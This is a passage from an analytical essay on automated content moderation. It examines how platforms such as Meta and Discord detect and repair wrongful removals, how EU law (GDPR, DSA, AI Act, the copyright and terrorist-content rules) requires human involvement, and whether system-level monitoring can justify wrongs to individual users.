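Repair depends heavily on record-keeping. If a platform keeps deleted posts for a while and logs which rule, model version or database entry caused each deletion, it can search for other posts wrongly removed by a known fault without waiting for complaints. If it ran the corrected software on a million old removals and 90,000 were no longer flagged for removal, moderators could check all 90,000 in about 214 shifts, at a minute per post. Platforms need to trace and review penalties in the same way, since the Oversight Board warns that wrongly recorded violations can accumulate quickly and lead to an account being disabled.

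### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and no user had reported it. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board's decision on the case, explains what went wrong.

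Meta's Media Matching Service banks store hashes of images that people have already judged. Some banks scan old posts as well as new uploads. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, so Facebook automatically removed identical copies.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. This precaution is sensible but probably too weak for the damage one entry can do. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 5% of harmless images. If she alone reviews 100 harmless images, and each decision affects only one post, she wrongly removes five posts. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently would both misjudge only one harmless image in 400, or 0.25 per 100. But if each banked image leads to 1,000 removals, they would still cause 250 wrongful removals for every 100 harmless images they review.

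Users appealed 215 of the cartoon's removals, and reviewers granted 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The user whose case reached the Board had lost the appeal, because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, and was presumably one of the five who lost. Users who win an appeal have no removal left to take to the Board, so the 210 who won could show that the system was wrong but had no way to get it fixed.

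Meta's monitoring did work. It had active alarms for banked content that went viral and for banked content with many successful appeals. Around the time Meta removed the user's post, the cartoon's removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image. Meta said some delay was normal but couldn't say when it would have dealt with the alert.

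After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and reversed the strikes and restrictions that had come with their removal. It had evidently been able to do this for everyone, including people who had never appealed.

The number of people affected is still secret. Meta spent a long time verifying the number of removals, then barred the Board from publishing it, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If users appealed 3 to 6% of the removals, roughly the rates on YouTube in 2020 and TikTok in 2025, there would have been between 3,600 and 7,200 removals.

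#### An automatic brake

The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a review of the banked image, that Meta set time limits for removing wrong entries, and that it publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta replied that no single team runs the banks, so it couldn't introduce one solution everywhere. For some established banks, Meta already pulled out entries with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review.

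Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. If the breaker were set to trip once ten appeals had succeeded and successes outnumbered failures, it would have tripped by the 15th decision on the cartoon at the latest, because only five of those appeals failed, and no engineer would have needed to read an alert first.

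However, a circuit breaker works only if people appeal and reviewers recognise the mistake. If a banked image leads to 200 removals in a community where 1% of people appeal, there will be only two appeals and the breaker will never trip.

Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. But the Board had asked for figures by policy, not by bank, and in the cartoon case the later step helped only the people who appealed and won.

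### Cleared but still banned

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, had a fault at the end of its moderation process in 2026. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that the company banned more than 8,000 users over harmless pictures, such as images of chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user said Discord had accused him of posting child sexual abuse material after he shared a Minecraft screenshot.

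*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026) reproduces the thread in which Discord explained the error. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material, and the company knows this can produce false matches. The system is supposed to pause a user's uploads until an employee has reviewed the match. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. Employees then reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the same bug kept the bans in place. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) describes the same two faults.

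Discord's human reviewers reached the right answer, so a sample of their decisions would have shown excellent accuracy without revealing the fault. Discord could have found it by counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned. That number should always be close to zero, and checking it doesn't require anyone to judge an image.

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, then another 200 over one weekend, after which Discord acted. If the bug began on 1 May and the bans were spread evenly, there were about 128 a day before that weekend and about 100 a day during it. The weekend was therefore probably no worse than usual, and an alarm for sudden increases might not have gone off. Public complaints seem to have prompted Discord to act. On the same assumptions, the average user in the first group was locked out for about a month.

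### Dietrich's review team and the Oversight Board

Dietrich wants the law to require regular reviews of the entire AI system by an independent team of human experts. The team would examine a large random sample of blocked or deleted posts and use complaints as further clues. Platforms could correct obvious mistakes at once, but the main purpose would be to find typical errors and systematic bias. The platform would then have to modify the system, for example by retraining it on posts from minorities or subcultures that it often misjudges.

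He contrasts this with the Oversight Board, which Meta set up voluntarily.

| | Dietrich's review team | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A legal duty | A commitment that Meta can revoke |
| Evidence | Random samples and complaints | Cases the Board selects from user appeals and Meta's referrals |
| Effect on the system | The platform must correct faults | Meta must answer recommendations but needn't follow them |
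| Effect on one post | No right to review or restoration | The Board's decision binds Meta |

The Oversight Board received about 20,000 cases in its first three months and accepted six. By April 2024 it had reassessed no more than 115 cases, fewer than three a month. The Board reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024 alone.

The Board's independence also has limits. Its money comes from Meta through a trust, although Dietrich describes its finances as independent. In July 2022, Meta approved another $150 million for three years (Meta, 2022). Meta said then that it was implementing or exploring the feasibility of 75% of the Board's 130 recommendations, so the figure includes ideas it might drop. Meta and the Board later agreed to report on this work twice a year instead of quarterly. Meta said this would help its teams prioritise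 the recommendations despite "bandwidth and resource constraints", so staff time was limiting corrections even before the cuts of 2026.

Still, a few well-chosen cases can reveal what a random sample would miss. The Board asked Meta 26 questions about the cartoon case and got full answers to 24, which is how it learned about the ignored alert. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* presents the Board as a growing resource for the whole industry, which seems fair for investigations of this kind.

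The Board has also helped turn a finding into a correction at least once. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allow them for medical education and the image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. The Board recommended that Meta get better at recognising text in images, and Meta introduced the change in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 pieces of content that Instagram would previously have removed. The figure doesn't show how many the reviewers left up. A similar change might help with the woman's video, if the software learned to notice that she was commenting on the message.

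#### What the review team would need

Dietrich's team would see far more than the Board does, but his outline provides for samples of deleted posts and none of posts that stayed up, even though he argues that missed hate speech silences people. A platform could therefore satisfy the team by deleting less.

He also deliberately leaves hash matching out of his analysis and concentrates on software that predicts whether a post is hateful. The cartoon shows why a review team couldn't ignore hash matching. Retraining would not have helped, because someone had to delete one entry from a database. In Discord's case, someone had to repair the link between a reviewer's decision and the status of an account.

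A fault that begins at a random moment between reviews goes unreviewed for half the interval on average, or about six months if the team reviews the system once a year. The team therefore couldn't replace daily monitoring, but it could check how well that monitoring leads to corrections, for instance by listing every alert that stayed open for more than a week and asking why.

Complaints could be more useful to the team than Dietrich suggests. At the Board's urging, Meta lets people who appeal say what they meant by a post. In February 2024, eight in ten of those appealing hate speech removals used this option, and a fifth of these said they had wanted to raise awareness. That is at least 1.1 million appeals from people in roughly the woman's position. Some may have chosen that answer because it sounded good, but the team could check a random few thousand of these appeals to estimate quite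 precisely how often the software misclassifies condemnation as hate speech.

It is less clear who should be able to stop the system. In Dietrich's outline, the experts find the faults and the platform makes the changes, so the company stays in command. An independent power to halt all automated removal would be dangerous, because it would also stop the automatic removal of threats and recordings of abuse. It would be easier to defend letting the team temporarily suspend automatic removal under one rule in one language once the error rate passed a published limit.

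Dietrich refuses to grant an individual right to restoration, but the law could still require platforms to repair their mistakes. A platform that has identified a faulty entry or model version could be required to restore everything wrongly removed because of it, as Meta eventually did with the cartoon. This would not help people affected by faults that nobody discovers.

### Meta's AI-first enforcement

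On paper, Meta's current reorganisation closely follows the human-in-command model. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators.

According to Meta, every new model must beat the existing systems in tests and meet accuracy benchmarks before it replaces them. The company then monitors it for unexpected changes in performance. People still write the policies, settle appeals over disabled accounts and decide on reports to the police.

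These are real powers of command, especially the power to refuse deployment. But a model that outperforms the old one may still be bad. If the old model gets 40% of its removals in a dialect wrong, a new one that gets 35% wrong would pass that comparison. The benchmarks could prevent this if they are strict enough and Meta tests that dialect separately. Meta promises that its teams can adjust models quickly, but it doesn't explain who may suspend one or whether it looks for people a faulty model has already harmed.

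The transition has also gone faster than "the next few years" suggests. Language models had taken over about half of human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios for the 50% figure.

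That headline refers to staff, whereas The Decoder's 90% refers to requests. The two can differ a lot. If software takes over the 90% of cases that need one minute each and leaves people the 10% that need five minutes each, people still have 36% of the original work. A company that then cut 90% of its reviewers would leave the rest with more than three times as much work as they could do.

At the same time, Meta has been changing the software. heise online reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. An error rate measured with one model doesn't carry over to another, so a switch like this requires new tests. Employees had already complained internally that the rollout was too fast and that the models were blocking or hiding harmless content.

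#### Who is left to act

In November 2026, Dupré reports, Meta employees told the Guardian that they were trying to moderate with "skeleton teams" and that some teams no longer existed. One said that reaching anyone able to help had become much harder, particularly with complicated cases, and that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to do it.

Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless and that users can appeal. It also cited its tests, in which AI made fewer mistakes than people. The parts of the reply that Dupré quotes do not address the disbanded teams.

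The employees are anonymous, and they have reason to be critical because their colleagues are losing their jobs. Their accounts can't show how many faults went uncorrected, but they describe the same problem as the cartoon case, in which nobody was responsible for handling an alert. Meta's accuracy figures can't refute these accounts, because the number of wrongful removals also depends on how long a fault lasts. If a new model causes 13% fewer wrongful removals per day during a fault, but the fault lasts 50% longer because nobody is responsible for it, total wrongful removals rise by about 30%.

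Fewer people could be enough if software took over more of the correction loop. A circuit breaker can pause a bad database entry without staff, and a language model could sort alerts or suggest which old removals to recheck. Meta has considered something similar for the whole company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters report on a plan for small groups of staff to oversee AI workers, with many teams shrinking by 60%. Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026) describes how the plan met an employee revolt and disappointing productivity. The plan wasn't specifically about moderation, but its results suggest caution about assuming that a much smaller team can do the same work.

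Some tasks in the loop also need people with authority. Software can suspend one image, but it is a policy decision whether to accept 3,000 more mistakes elsewhere to help a dialect group, or whether to stop a model that saves the company money. The Decoder reports expected savings of billions of dollars a year, although Meta denies that cost is the reason for the change.

People who can stop a system also need something to replace it. Once the contracts with outside moderators have ended, the people in command can't switch off the software without leaving violations online. The reserve of reviewers needn't be large if it only has to cover pauses in small parts of the system. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply about 5.3 million removals a day on Facebook and Instagram. To handle 1% of these manually, Meta would need about 130 reviewers on shift at one minute per case, or 630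 at five minutes. They would have to know the right languages and be available at short notice, which is difficult if the company has to hire them after the fault appears.

Meta could settle much of the dispute with its employees by publishing how long alerts stay open, how often it has paused or withdrawn a model, and how many posts it has restored without an appeal. It could also run drills in which a small team secretly adds a harmless image to a matching bank, posts copies from test accounts, and measures how long it takes for someone to remove the entry and for every copy to reappear.

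## When European law requires a person in the decision

EU law limits companies' freedom to decide where people step in, but it seldom requires a person to review a post before software removes it. The closest rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation's preamble gives online loan applications and recruitment as examples, not deleted posts, so lawyers disagree about how far the rule applies to moderation.

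### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a general prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects. The article has three exceptions.

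| Exception | Condition | Protection for the person affected |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person | The company must offer human intervention on request, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | The law itself must contain suitable safeguards |
| Consent | The person has explicitly agreed | As for a contract |

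The human intervention in the table comes after the decision. Article 22 therefore requires a person to be involved before the decision only if the decision is significant and no exception applies. If the contract or consent exception applies, the article requires something close to complaint review.

Software alone deleted the woman's video about her hate mail, so the prohibition covers her case only if losing the video affects her significantly. The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) says some removals could have such an effect. It relies on an older test, under which the effects must be great enough "to be worthy of attention", for instance because they are lasting or exclude someone. A single deleted video might not meet that test, but a journalist's report deleted on the day of an election might.

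The loss of an account meets this test more easily. In its draft, the EDPB says that suspending someone for abusive behaviour is likely to significantly affect their rights. It discusses suspensions under Article 23 of the DSA, which covers people who frequently post manifestly illegal content or file unfounded complaints. The platform must warn them first, suspend them only for a reasonable period and decide case by case. The EDPB expects these safeguards to prevent automated decisions. But Article 23 may not cover a permanent ban under a platform's own rules, which is apparently what Camille Hanson received.

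According to the draft, suspended users also keep their GDPR rights, including the right to take their data elsewhere while the platform still holds it. Using that right could save a user's photos, though it wouldn't restore Hanson's audience.

### When a score is already the decision

A platform might try to avoid Article 22 by having a moderator approve whatever the software proposes. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in case C-634/21 in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender rejected a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

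The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency arrived at the score, and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything.

The EDPB's draft applies this idea to moderation. A removal still counts as solely automated if the person involved draws strongly on the software's recommendation. Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and the review is more than a token gesture.

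In its reply to the draft, Meta reads the judgment more narrowly, as covering preparatory analysis only when a third party relies on it decisively. A platform does differ from a lender in that it runs both the classifier and the moderation team, so it can't blame another company for the score. But a moderator who simply confirms the score protects the user no better than a lender who does the same protects a loan applicant, so the EDPB's reading fits the purpose of the judgment better.

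Neither the Court nor the draft defines how much reliance is too much. A high approval rate doesn't settle whether moderators rely too much on the software. To test their reliance, a platform could show the same 1,000 borderline posts to two groups of moderators, only one of which sees the software's recommendations. If the group without recommendations removes 600 posts and the other removes 850, the recommendations have changed at least 250 outcomes, which would be good evidence that moderators draw strongly on them. If the totals are 600 and 610, the platform should still check whether both groups removed the same posts.

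### What changed in the final guidelines

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) dates from 17 September 2026. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) counts 33 replies to the draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Many of these objected to the use of Article 22.

Meta argued that removals, demotions and even account suspensions don't meet the threshold for a significant effect. It compared them with decisions about credit, health care, jobs and education. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, made a similar argument about most removals that platforms make on their own initiative. CIPL (2025), a policy centre at a law firm, warned against stretching the rules beyond what the law justifies.

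This is convincing for a deleted joke, but Meta's own list of significant decisions includes those that affect someone's "financial circumstances". Hanson and her husband ran their business through the accounts they lost, so the ban probably hurt their finances more than a refused loan would have.

Meta also said that the draft ignored the human oversight provided by appeals and by the company's general supervision of its algorithms. This argument is weak under Article 22, which gives people a right to human intervention after certain automated decisions. If a decision no longer counted as automated because someone could appeal it later, that right would almost never apply.

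Meta also argued that some software analyses content in anonymous form, without processing personal data. That may be true of the analysis, but the platform still has to link the result to an account to notify the author or record a penalty.

The companies' practical objection is stronger. Meta says it would be impossible for people to review automated safety decisions at this scale, and that trying to do so would conflict with the DSA's requirement to act swiftly. Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) also calls the expected level of human involvement impractical.

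However, Article 22 covers only significant decisions, which greatly reduces the amount of human review needed. Instagram reported closing 18.5 million accounts in its fourth DSA report. If that report covers six months, reviewing every closure for five minutes would take about 1,200 moderators on shift each day. Many of the accounts were probably fake, with no genuine user to protect, so far fewer cases would be difficult. Moderators could realistically check most bans of established accounts before they take effect, even if they can't check every deleted comment.

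By contrast, EDRi's *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) welcomed the draft's attention to error rates and said that human oversight must be effective and informed. EDRi considers such oversight impossible, and the system incompatible with the GDPR, where the people running a machine learning system can't understand its logic. This goes too far for reviewing individual posts, because a moderator can tell that the woman is condemning the racist message without knowing how the classifier arrived at 0.96. Opacity is a bigger problem for people who have to find out why the software keeps deleting videos like hers.

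#### The exception for moderation

The final guidelines make the companies' position easier. According to the EDPB, they recognise that moderation is a matter of substantial public interest and that the DSA provides suitable safeguards. This brings moderation under the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the draft had already hinted at for reports of illegal content.

The reference to substantial public interest also matters because Article 22 sets stricter conditions for automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. A video about racist hate mail may well reveal its author's ethnic origin. Without her explicit consent, the platform needs a substantial public interest to justify using that information.

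If the exception applies, the GDPR no longer requires a person to be involved before the removal. The woman has to rely instead on the DSA's safeguards, mainly the statement of reasons and the complaint procedure. Google had argued that the DSA "expressly authorises" automated moderation. This slightly overstates the case, because the DSA mostly regulates automated tools on the assumption that platforms may use them, but the EDPB has largely accepted Google's conclusion.

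The scope of the exception is less clear. The new passage is in the section on reports of illegal content, but nearly all moderation decisions in the EU enforce platforms' own terms. Google complained that the draft dealt only with illegal content. A platform that deletes lawful posts under its terms might have to rely on the contract exception and show that automated decisions are necessary. The user would then have an explicit right to human intervention, which is harder to satisfy with general supervision than the disputed wording of DSA Article 20(6).

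The guidelines bind neither the courts nor the platforms directly, so the Court of Justice may still draw the line elsewhere.

The GDPR also requires some oversight of whole systems before anyone uses them. Under Article 35, a company must assess the impact of data processing that is likely to create high risks for people. The draft says that automated searches for illegal content will probably need such an assessment, and that the company may have to consult the data protection authority if high risks remain. Meta objected to making these assessments routine for every systemic risk under the DSA. The summary of the final version still says that an assessment is likely to be mandatory when a platform identifies a systemic risk.

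### The AI Act's list of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Dietrich points out that these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". He reads them as alternative forms of oversight, which leaves developers considerable freedom.

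On either a strict or a loose reading, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. A moderation system could therefore delete the woman's video automatically and still comply with Article 14, as long as someone had the power to reverse the decision and stop the system.

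Article 14 doesn't currently apply to moderation. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Removing posts from social networks is not among them.

#### Dietrich's case for adding moderation

Dietrich argues that the individual right to freedom of expression applies on the largest networks because they invite everyone and have become a central place for public debate. He calls them a "quasi-public forum". A private host, by contrast, may exclude someone from a garden party over the guest's politics without violating the guest's freedom of expression.

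Wrongful removals and missed hate speech can then both threaten this right. The AI Act treats serious threats to fundamental rights as a reason to classify a system as high-risk, so Dietrich concludes that automated removal of hate speech belongs on the high-risk list.

Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed and it falls within one of the eight existing areas. The argument about risk is plausible, but moderation doesn't fit easily into any of those areas. The closest is probably democratic processes, but the entry there concerns systems intended to influence elections or voting, which isn't the purpose of a hate speech classifier. To include moderation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU would probably have to amend the Act themselves. Parliament did propose adding social media platforms'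 recommender systems, which select and rank content rather than delete it, but dropped this in the final negotiations.

#### What the DSA already covers

The main counter-argument is that the DSA already regulates moderation. Meta makes this point against Article 22, citing the DSA's duties to disclose automation and handle appeals. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression and undergo audits. The argument applies to the AI Act as well, and the Act's preamble supports it. According to the preamble, AI systems built into very large platforms are subject to the DSA's risk management rules, so the platforms should generally be presumed to meet the corresponding duties under the AI Act.

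Adding moderation to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems would change little for the woman. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and the DSA already entitles her to a statement of reasons.

The addition would matter more for companies that sell moderation software to other websites. The DSA's duties fall on the platform, so a small forum that buys a classifier is responsible for the classifier's mistakes without knowing much about how it works. The AI Act would require the developer to test the classifier, document its limits and build in logging. These requirements are a better argument for Dietrich's proposal than the hope that people would make more of the decisions, though they would also raise costs for small suppliers.

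The Act's duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Neither date affects content moderation unless lawmakers add it to Annex III.

### Copyright and the limits of automatic blocking

The Court's most detailed ruling on automatic filters concerns copyright. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes services such as YouTube liable for users' unauthorised uploads of protected works unless the services meet several conditions. One is that they make their best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have told them about.

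In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the central part of this rule. It argued that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically, and that filters would block lawful material before anyone had seen it. In April 2022 the Court agreed that large platforms would have to use filters and that this restricts freedom of expression, but it upheld the rule because it found that the directive contains enough safeguards.

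One safeguard is the directive's complaint procedure, which requires human review. The Court treated this procedure as an addition to limits on the filter itself. If the procedure had been enough on its own, platforms could have blocked anything doubtful and restored the lawful uploads later.

The most important limit in the directive is that platforms' measures must not prevent lawful uploads from being available, whereas platforms only have to make their best efforts against infringements. The Court held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Rightholders must first supply the relevant information.

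Suppose a critic uploads a review that includes 20 seconds of a film. Software can recognise the clip almost perfectly, but it may not be able to tell whether it is a lawful quotation. The platform can automatically block a complete copy of the film, but it should leave the review up unless someone can establish that it is unlawful. The European Commission's 2021 guidance also envisages a quick human review, before blocking, of some uploads that could seriously harm rightholders.

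The Court didn't specify how many mistakes a filter may make. A filter that blocks a million uploads with a precision of 99% blocks 10,000 lawful ones. A literal reading of the duty not to block lawful uploads would prohibit that filter, and probably every other filter too. The Court's use of the word "adequately" suggests some tolerance for mistakes.

The Court had used a similar idea in 2019, in a case about Facebook insults against the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek (C-18/18). It held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal, as long as the platform doesn't have to assess the equivalent posts independently. A judge examines the original post, and software can then search for identical or equivalent ones.

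If the same principle applied to all hate speech, software could delete copies of a racist video that someone had already judged, but it couldn't delete the woman's new video just because it contains a slur. But both rulings concern what the law may require of platforms, and a platform that deletes her video under its own terms isn't carrying out a legal duty to filter. The DSA requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, but no court has yet derived an equally specific limit on hate speech classifiers from that general duty.

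The copyright case also complicates Dietrich's choice between reviewing every removal and monitoring the system afterwards. The Court accepted that people can't check every upload, so it limited what software may decide alone.

### Terrorist content

Under Article 3 of the Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a platform to remove specific terrorist content within one hour. The authority must decide that the material is terrorist content before the platform acts, but the platform has little time to disagree.

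Article 5 covers the measures platforms take without a removal order for each item. If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because the service has received two or more final removal orders within a year, the service must take measures against the spread of such content. It can largely choose which measures to take, and the regulation doesn't oblige it to use automated tools. If it uses technical measures, it must provide effective safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

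The regulation doesn't say whether people must verify each item, or do so before its removal. "Oversight" could mean supervising the whole system, while "verification" suggests checking particular decisions. The aim of avoiding wrongful removals is a good reason to check at least some posts in advance. People could judge new or ambiguous material and leave exact copies to the software.

Even exact copies can be difficult to judge, because the same recording can be propaganda in one post and evidence in another, and the regulation protects material that people share for journalism, education, art or research, or to counter terrorism. Users can complain about a removal, and platforms must normally keep removed material for six months, so a wrongly deleted recording should still exist when someone reviews the complaint.

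These laws most likely require a person to review the woman's video only after it is removed, and only if she complains. The table shows when each rule involves a person and what that person examines.

| Rule | When a person is involved | What the person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, significant decision without an exception | Before the decision takes effect | The individual decision |
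| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | Afterwards, on request | The individual decision |
| GDPR Article 22, exception for moderation through the DSA | After a complaint | The individual complaint, or only the complaint system on a looser reading of DSA Article 20(6) |
| GDPR Article 35 | Before high-risk processing begins | The planned system |
| DSA Article 37 | Afterwards, in a yearly audit | The platform's systems and compliance |
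| AI Act Article 14 (not currently applicable to moderation) | During design and use | The system, with the power to override individual outputs |
| Copyright Directive Article 17 | After a complaint, with limits on what filters may block beforehand | The individual upload |
| Terrorist Content Regulation Article 3 | Before removal, at the national authority | The specific content |
| Terrorist Content Regulation Article 5 | Not specified | The technical measures and at least some of their decisions |

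## Can wrongs to individuals be justified by a better system?

Under most of these laws, software may silence someone first, and a person looks at the case later, if at all. Suppose a platform's samples show that in March its software wrongly deleted 1,000 videos like the woman's, in which people quote racist abuse to condemn it. Engineers retrain the software, and from April the number falls to 400 a month. By the end of December the retraining has spared 5,400 people, but not the woman, who lost her video in March.

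Dietrich admits that ex-post monitoring doesn't stop current violations of freedom of expression, and his proposal gives users no right to a human review or to have their posts restored. He defends this with what he calls a consequentialist argument, based on how much social networks have increased people's opportunities to speak. Consequentialists judge an arrangement by its overall results. On a rights-based view, some rights protect a person even when overriding them would produce better results overall. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such rights "trumps".

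Dietrich takes rights seriously, but he sees them on both sides because he thinks hate speech silences its targets. A defender of the rights-based view can reply that the platform itself silences the woman, while other users silence the targets of abuse. That reply depends on the claim that silencing someone is worse than failing to protect someone from being silenced. Dietrich would reject that claim, since he thinks the state must secure the right equally for everyone.

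### What individual protection consists of

A person can have some kinds of protection without others. Notice means the platform tells the woman that it has deleted her video, and giving reasons means it tells her why. A hearing lets her explain that she was condemning the message. Timely restoration returns the video while people still want to watch it. Equal treatment means her risk of a wrongful removal doesn't depend on her dialect or skin colour. Respect is harder to define, but it includes treating her explanation as worth an answer.

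| Protection | Ex-ante human review | Complaint review | Ex-post monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Secures it if the reviewer spots the mistake | Leaves it out | Secures it only for some later posts |
| Notice | Leaves it out | Depends on it | Leaves it out |
| Reasons | Weak: the reviewer may record them without telling the user | Secures them if the answer addresses her objection | Explains patterns of error, not her case |
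| Hearing | Leaves it out: the reviewer sees only the post | Secures it if someone considers her explanation | Leaves it out |
| Timely restoration | Unnecessary if the reviewer is right, absent otherwise | Weak: often comes too late | Leaves it out unless the platform also repairs known faults |
| Equal treatment | Weak: depends on reviewers' languages and blind spots | Weak: favours people who complain | Strongest, if the samples cover small groups |
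| Respect | Weak if the review is hurried | Possible, with a careful answer | Disputed |

Everything in the complaint column depends on notifying users, which software can do at almost no cost. A platform that cannot afford human review of every removal can therefore still afford to notify every affected user.

### The claim that nothing better exists

Dietrich gives three reasons for accepting ex-post monitoring despite these gaps. One is that there is no better option at this scale. To prevent every wrongful removal, the law would have to ban social networks, which would be much worse for free speech. Leaving everything up would let abuse drive people away. Society therefore has to use AI systems that make mistakes, and keep improving them.

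Dietrich takes the two extremes from Douek, who also points out that "No legal system guarantees a right to an accurate decision". Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but they still tell the accused the charge, hear their defence and allow an appeal. Dietrich's argument shows that a large platform can't guarantee users a right never to suffer a mistake, but it doesn't rule out a right to a fair procedure.

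He also argues against a right to complain because human review would become impossible if everyone used it. The courts would also collapse if everyone with a grievance sued. TikTok's EU moderators could handle the current number of complaints but not a fourfold increase, so the right might need limits, such as priority for complaints about lost accounts.

Dietrich makes a stronger point when he says that disadvantaged people may complain less. This is a good reason to add random samples, but it doesn't justify refusing a review to those who do complain. His proposal already allows platforms to correct obvious mistakes immediately. Once a platform has recognised a mistake, restoring the post takes very little extra work, so a consequentialist has as much reason as anyone to want it back online.

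### The claim that mistakes are occasional

Dietrich also argues that an AI system's mistakes are less serious than classical censorship, which bans particular people or opinions. These mistakes typically affect users only occasionally and arbitrarily, and the users still have plenty of other opportunities to speak.

One can read this as a bargain in which everyone accepts the same small risk of losing a post in return for a network where more people dare to speak. It works only if everyone shares the risk. Suppose 10,000 people each post 100 times a year, and the software wrongly removes 1% of their posts, or 10,000 a year. If the mistakes are random, the average user loses one post and only about 34 people lose five or more. If the mistakes all fall on 200 people, each of them loses half of what they post. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but those 200 people have no reason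 to accept the bargain.

Dietrich agrees that a biased system comes closer to censorship, and he expects monitoring to find the bias and retraining to remove it. But random sampling may take months to reveal a fault that affects only a small group. Until then, complaint review may be that group's only protection, so it is odd to give up a right to such review because monitoring will eventually help.

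His argument doesn't work for disabled accounts either. One mistake can end all of a person's opportunities to speak on a platform, even if such mistakes are rare. It can also cost people like the Hansons, who ran their business through Facebook and Instagram, their income.

Arbitrariness doesn't always make a restriction milder. The woman may feel less insulted because the platform had nothing against her opinion. But someone living under a censor may at least know which opinions to avoid, whereas she can't learn anything useful from a random deletion. Automated removal also looks more like censorship because, as Douek points out, most of it happens at upload. It therefore works as a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone has heard it.

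Still, Dietrich is right about many ordinary cases. Having a joke about football taken down for a day is a small wrong, far less serious than imprisonment. The argument could justify a simpler procedure for such cases than for account bans.

### The claim that monitoring allows milder measures

Dietrich's remaining reason is that people who steer a whole system can rank posts lower instead of deleting them, an option he finds missing from the classical human rights view. Douek similarly argues for labels and reduced distribution because they don't directly stop anyone from speaking.

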